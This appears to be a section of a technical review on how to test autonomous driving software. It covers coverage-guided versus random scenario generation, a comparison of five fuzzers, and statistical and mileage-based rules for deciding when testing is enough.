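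Coverage guidance made the largest difference for two faults that appear only during overtaking. The share of runs that revealed each of them was 16 percentage points higher with guidance, compared with 3 to 6 points higher for the other five faults. Hawkins and Alexander suggest that the method chose maps with longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake. They expect coverage guidance to help more with mature software, because its remaining faults are harder to trigger.

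### Subtler faults at a junction

A second test used the simulator CARLA. Tahir and Alexander built a generator that combines conditions at a T-junction, such as the amount of rain and the other vehicle's route, and favours those it has used least. They compared it with random generation on a car that brakes when its camera detects another vehicle too close in front. When they planted faults in the car's software, random generation produced more failures than their generator did.

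In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) suspected that those faults had been too easy to find, so they repeated the comparison with milder versions.

| Setting in the car's software | Normal value | Earlier fault | Milder fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence required to accept a detection | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image in which a vehicle counts as a danger | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
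| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

Proma and Alexander expected coverage guidance to do better this time, but it still showed no advantage over random generation. The coverage-guided tests produced fewer failures with the fault in the braking distance than with no fault. They suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may be responsible. Chance is another possible explanation, since repeated runs of the same test in CARLA often end differently. Proma and Alexander propose adding pedestrians, cyclists and more kinds of road to the situations.

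Counting crashes may also have put coverage guidance at a disadvantage. Suppose a fault causes a crash in only one of ten kinds of situation. A method that spreads 100 runs evenly across the ten kinds will produce 10 crashes. A random generator that creates this situation in 30% of its runs will produce 30, but both methods have found the same fault. If the generator creates the situation only once in 1,000 runs, 100 random runs have less than a 10% chance of including it, while the even method still tests it ten times. Coverage guidance should therefore help most with situations that a random generator rarely produces, and a crash count can hide this advantage. Both experiments also planted faults mainly in how the car senses or follows the road, so they provide little evidence about faults in how it chooses between candidate paths.

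### Five fuzzers in 500 hours

In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Yang, Zhou and Chen compared five existing fuzzers on two learned driving systems, InterFuser and LMDrive, and on Autoware. They did not plant faults. Each run lasted ten hours. All fuzzers started from the same sets of 100 scenarios and used the same rules for detecting collisions and other violations.

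The researchers also measured code coverage and map waypoint coverage. For waypoint coverage, they placed a point every five metres along the roads and calculated the share of these points that the ego vehicle visited. The table shows the results for InterFuser, with coverage figures averaged over two maps.

| Fuzzer | Violations after 5 hours | Violations after 10 hours | Waypoints visited |
|---|---|---|---|
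| TM-Fuzzer | 58.5 | 85.0 | 72.1% |
| ScenarioFuzz | 61.0 | 73.3 | 65.5% |
| DriveFuzz | 36.3 | 63.0 | 46.5% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 30.0 | 48.5 | 45.1% |
| SAMOTA | 20.8 | 26.8 | 7.9% |

Code coverage hardly differed between the fuzzers. On InterFuser, it ranged from 32.40% to 32.45%, a difference of fewer than ten lines, even though TM-Fuzzer found three times as many violations as SAMOTA. On Autoware, it ranged from 13.35% to 14.30%, but most of the extra lines covered were code that monitors the computer's resources. In Autoware's planning code, four fuzzers reached 11.12% and ScenarioFuzz reached 11.16%.

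The five fuzzers ranked in the same order by waypoint coverage as by number of violations. This was also true for LMDrive, and on Autoware only the last two swapped places. The rankings matched less closely on single maps. For example, when testing InterFuser in the smaller town, TM-Fuzzer visited more of the map than any other fuzzer but came third in violations.

Part of this agreement comes from how Yang and colleagues count violations. They treat two violations of the same type as duplicates only if they occur within 30 metres and ten seconds of each other. If one fault makes the ego vehicle turn too wide at ten junctions, that can count as ten violations. A fuzzer that visits more junctions will then find more violations, even if it finds no additional faults.

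Not every violation was the ego vehicle's fault either. The researchers checked 100 violations by hand and found 13 false alarms, including 12 of the 34 collisions. In some of those 12, another car had hit the ego vehicle from behind.

The starting scenarios could also change the outcome. SAMOTA found 10 violations in LMDrive from one starting set and 50 from another, although the researchers had generated both sets in the same way for the same map. ScenarioFuzz beat DriveFuzz by 70 to 62 from one set and lost by 61 to 64 from another. Yang and colleagues recommend averaging over several maps and several sets per map. The runs also need repeating, because the 500 hours amount to one ten-hour run for each combination of fuzzer, system and starting set, so some of the difference between 10 and 50 may be luck.

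### The missing test of weight coverage

The published results for weight coverage and parameter coverage don't show whether either measure predicts fault detection. A fair test would need different kinds of faults from the mutants used to measure coverage. If researchers planted wrong weights as faults, suites with high weight coverage would have a built-in advantage, because they include, for each covered weight, a scenario in which changing that weight affects the drive. Planting faults such as a forgotten term for oncoming cars or a missing safety margin would be a more demanding test.

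### Stopping at full marks

The simplest stopping rule is to test until coverage reaches 100%. In the 2019 car experiment, random testing found all seven planted faults with 36% coverage, so this rule would have continued testing long after the last one was found. Testing might never have stopped, because about 46 of the 216 cells were still empty after 20,000 maps, and nobody knows how many of those can be filled.

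Alexander and colleagues distinguish criteria whose percentage a tester can calculate from those for which 100% is also achievable in practice. A target of 90% is easier to reach, but they note that it is quite unclear how much confidence a percentage below 100 should give.

Short lists cause the opposite problem. Three scenarios can cover all six weights of Laurent and colleagues' planner, so the rule would let testing stop almost immediately.

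### Stopping when discoveries become rare

A tester can stop when further tests rarely reveal anything new, instead of aiming for a fixed score. WM-Cov's stopping rule includes a version of this idea. The hard part is estimating how much remains undiscovered.

*Reachable Code Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the tests already run to estimate statistically how much code a fuzzer could reach if it ran indefinitely. Analysing the program gives an upper limit, but no general procedure can decide whether a particular piece of code is reachable. The statistical estimate becomes more accurate as testing continues, and the tester can compare it with the coverage so far.

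Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that they haven't seen yet. A standard estimate, published by the statistician Anne Chao in 1984, is

total = observed + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.

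The same formula works for causes of failure. Suppose 500 random scenarios reveal 12 different causes, of which 4 appeared in only one run each and 2 in two runs each. The estimated total is 12 + 16/4 = 16, so testing has found about three quarters of them. The standard Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new cause as the number of causes seen in only one run divided by the total number of runs, here 4/500 or 0.8%.

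Both formulas assume that every run comes from the same random source. A fuzzer breaks this assumption because it chooses new tests based on earlier results. The formulas also treat all causes alike, so the 0.8% could refer to a scraped kerb or a head-on collision.

A more basic limit is that a method can stop finding new faults long before it has found all those in the driving system. In the fuzzer comparison, SAMOTA found only six new violations in InterFuser during its second five hours. A tester using SAMOTA alone might have stopped with about 27 violations, whereas TM-Fuzzer found 85. ScenarioFuzz also slowed down, from 61 violations in the first half to about 12 in the second, and TM-Fuzzer overtook it. A falling rate of discovery is therefore a good reason to try another method before stopping.

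### Stopping after enough miles

Distance driven gives a direct estimate of how often a vehicle crashes and requires no list of situations or decisions. If fatal crashes occur at random with a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is

P = e^(−r × m)

Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle does no worse, its developer needs enough crash-free miles that a vehicle with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of driving them without a fatal crash:

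m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles

If one fatal crash occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. Yang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock that also puts the figure in the hundreds of millions of miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need almost 14 years. Three thousand cars would need less than six months, but putting that many on the road is in effect a decision to release the software. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the planner, unless there is reason to think the change didn't affect safety.

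Alexander and colleagues repeat the well-known limit that testing alone can't support a claim of fewer than one dangerous software failure in 10,000 hours. At 25 miles per hour, one fatal crash per 100 million miles is one in 4 million hours, which is 400 times as strict as that limit. They argue that developers can make stronger claims by combining tests with other kinds of evidence.

Driving many miles does reveal faults that no criterion has an item for. The planner without the safety margin pulls out when the oncoming car is between 40 and 50 metres away. Suppose it meets such a gap once every 10,000 miles, and the oncoming driver fails to brake one time in 100. It would then crash once per million miles on average, and three million miles of driving would have a 95% chance of including at least one crash.

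Simulation can provide the miles more cheaply, but the result depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic. Most simulation time also goes to uneventful driving. Subset simulation avoids this by splitting a rare event into steps. If one scenario in ten comes fairly close to a crash, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for six steps, the probability of the event is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per step, the tester needs 6,000 runs to estimate it, whereas a million ordinary runs would produce the event only once on average.

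### What a carmaker's engineers ask

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some engineers already use subset simulation and related methods. The researchers worked with 21 practitioners at a large car company and searched the research literature for answers to the company's questions about testing.

Four of the practitioners proposed 12 questions, six of them about the completeness of testing. One was which coverage metrics define "enough testing" when the vehicle interacts with other road users. Five practitioners rated the questions for importance and urgency on a scale from 1 to 5, and the question about metrics averaged only 2.8. Two questions rated highest, at 4.4 each. One was how a system's architecture affects how it should be tested. The other was how to argue that testing is complete for end-to-end systems, which learn to turn sensor data directly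 into driving.

The researchers selected 17 papers. Sixteen described ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. It selects recordings of particular manoeuvres, such as lane changes, learns which combinations of speeds and distances occur together, and generates plausible variations. (The low number partly reflects the search, which was limited to end-to-end systems and so left out most work on hand-written planners.)

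The practitioners said this paper matched their own approach of using real driving data to improve scenario coverage. They also valued tests computed to be as hard as possible but still manageable, because differences between versions of a system show most clearly near the limit of safety. But much of their test material is recordings they can't easily modify, and even simple scenarios have many parameters. Song and colleagues report that it remains unresolved what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it meaningfully, and how it relates to safety.

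### What standards ask for

The aviation software standard DO-178C sets an explicit target by requiring MC/DC. Alexander and colleagues call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC extremely flimsy, but they consider the requirement justifiable because MC/DC is only one part of a broader safety effort. They see the same role for situation coverage.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 calls for representative scenarios and the 2026 UNECE regulation for a demonstration of safety, but agreement on what is sufficient has developed slowly. In *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) reviewed research published up to August 2019 and found no standard procedure for testing self-driving vehicles. In May 2026, Song and colleagues still listed the lack of established acceptance criteria as one reason such testing is difficult.
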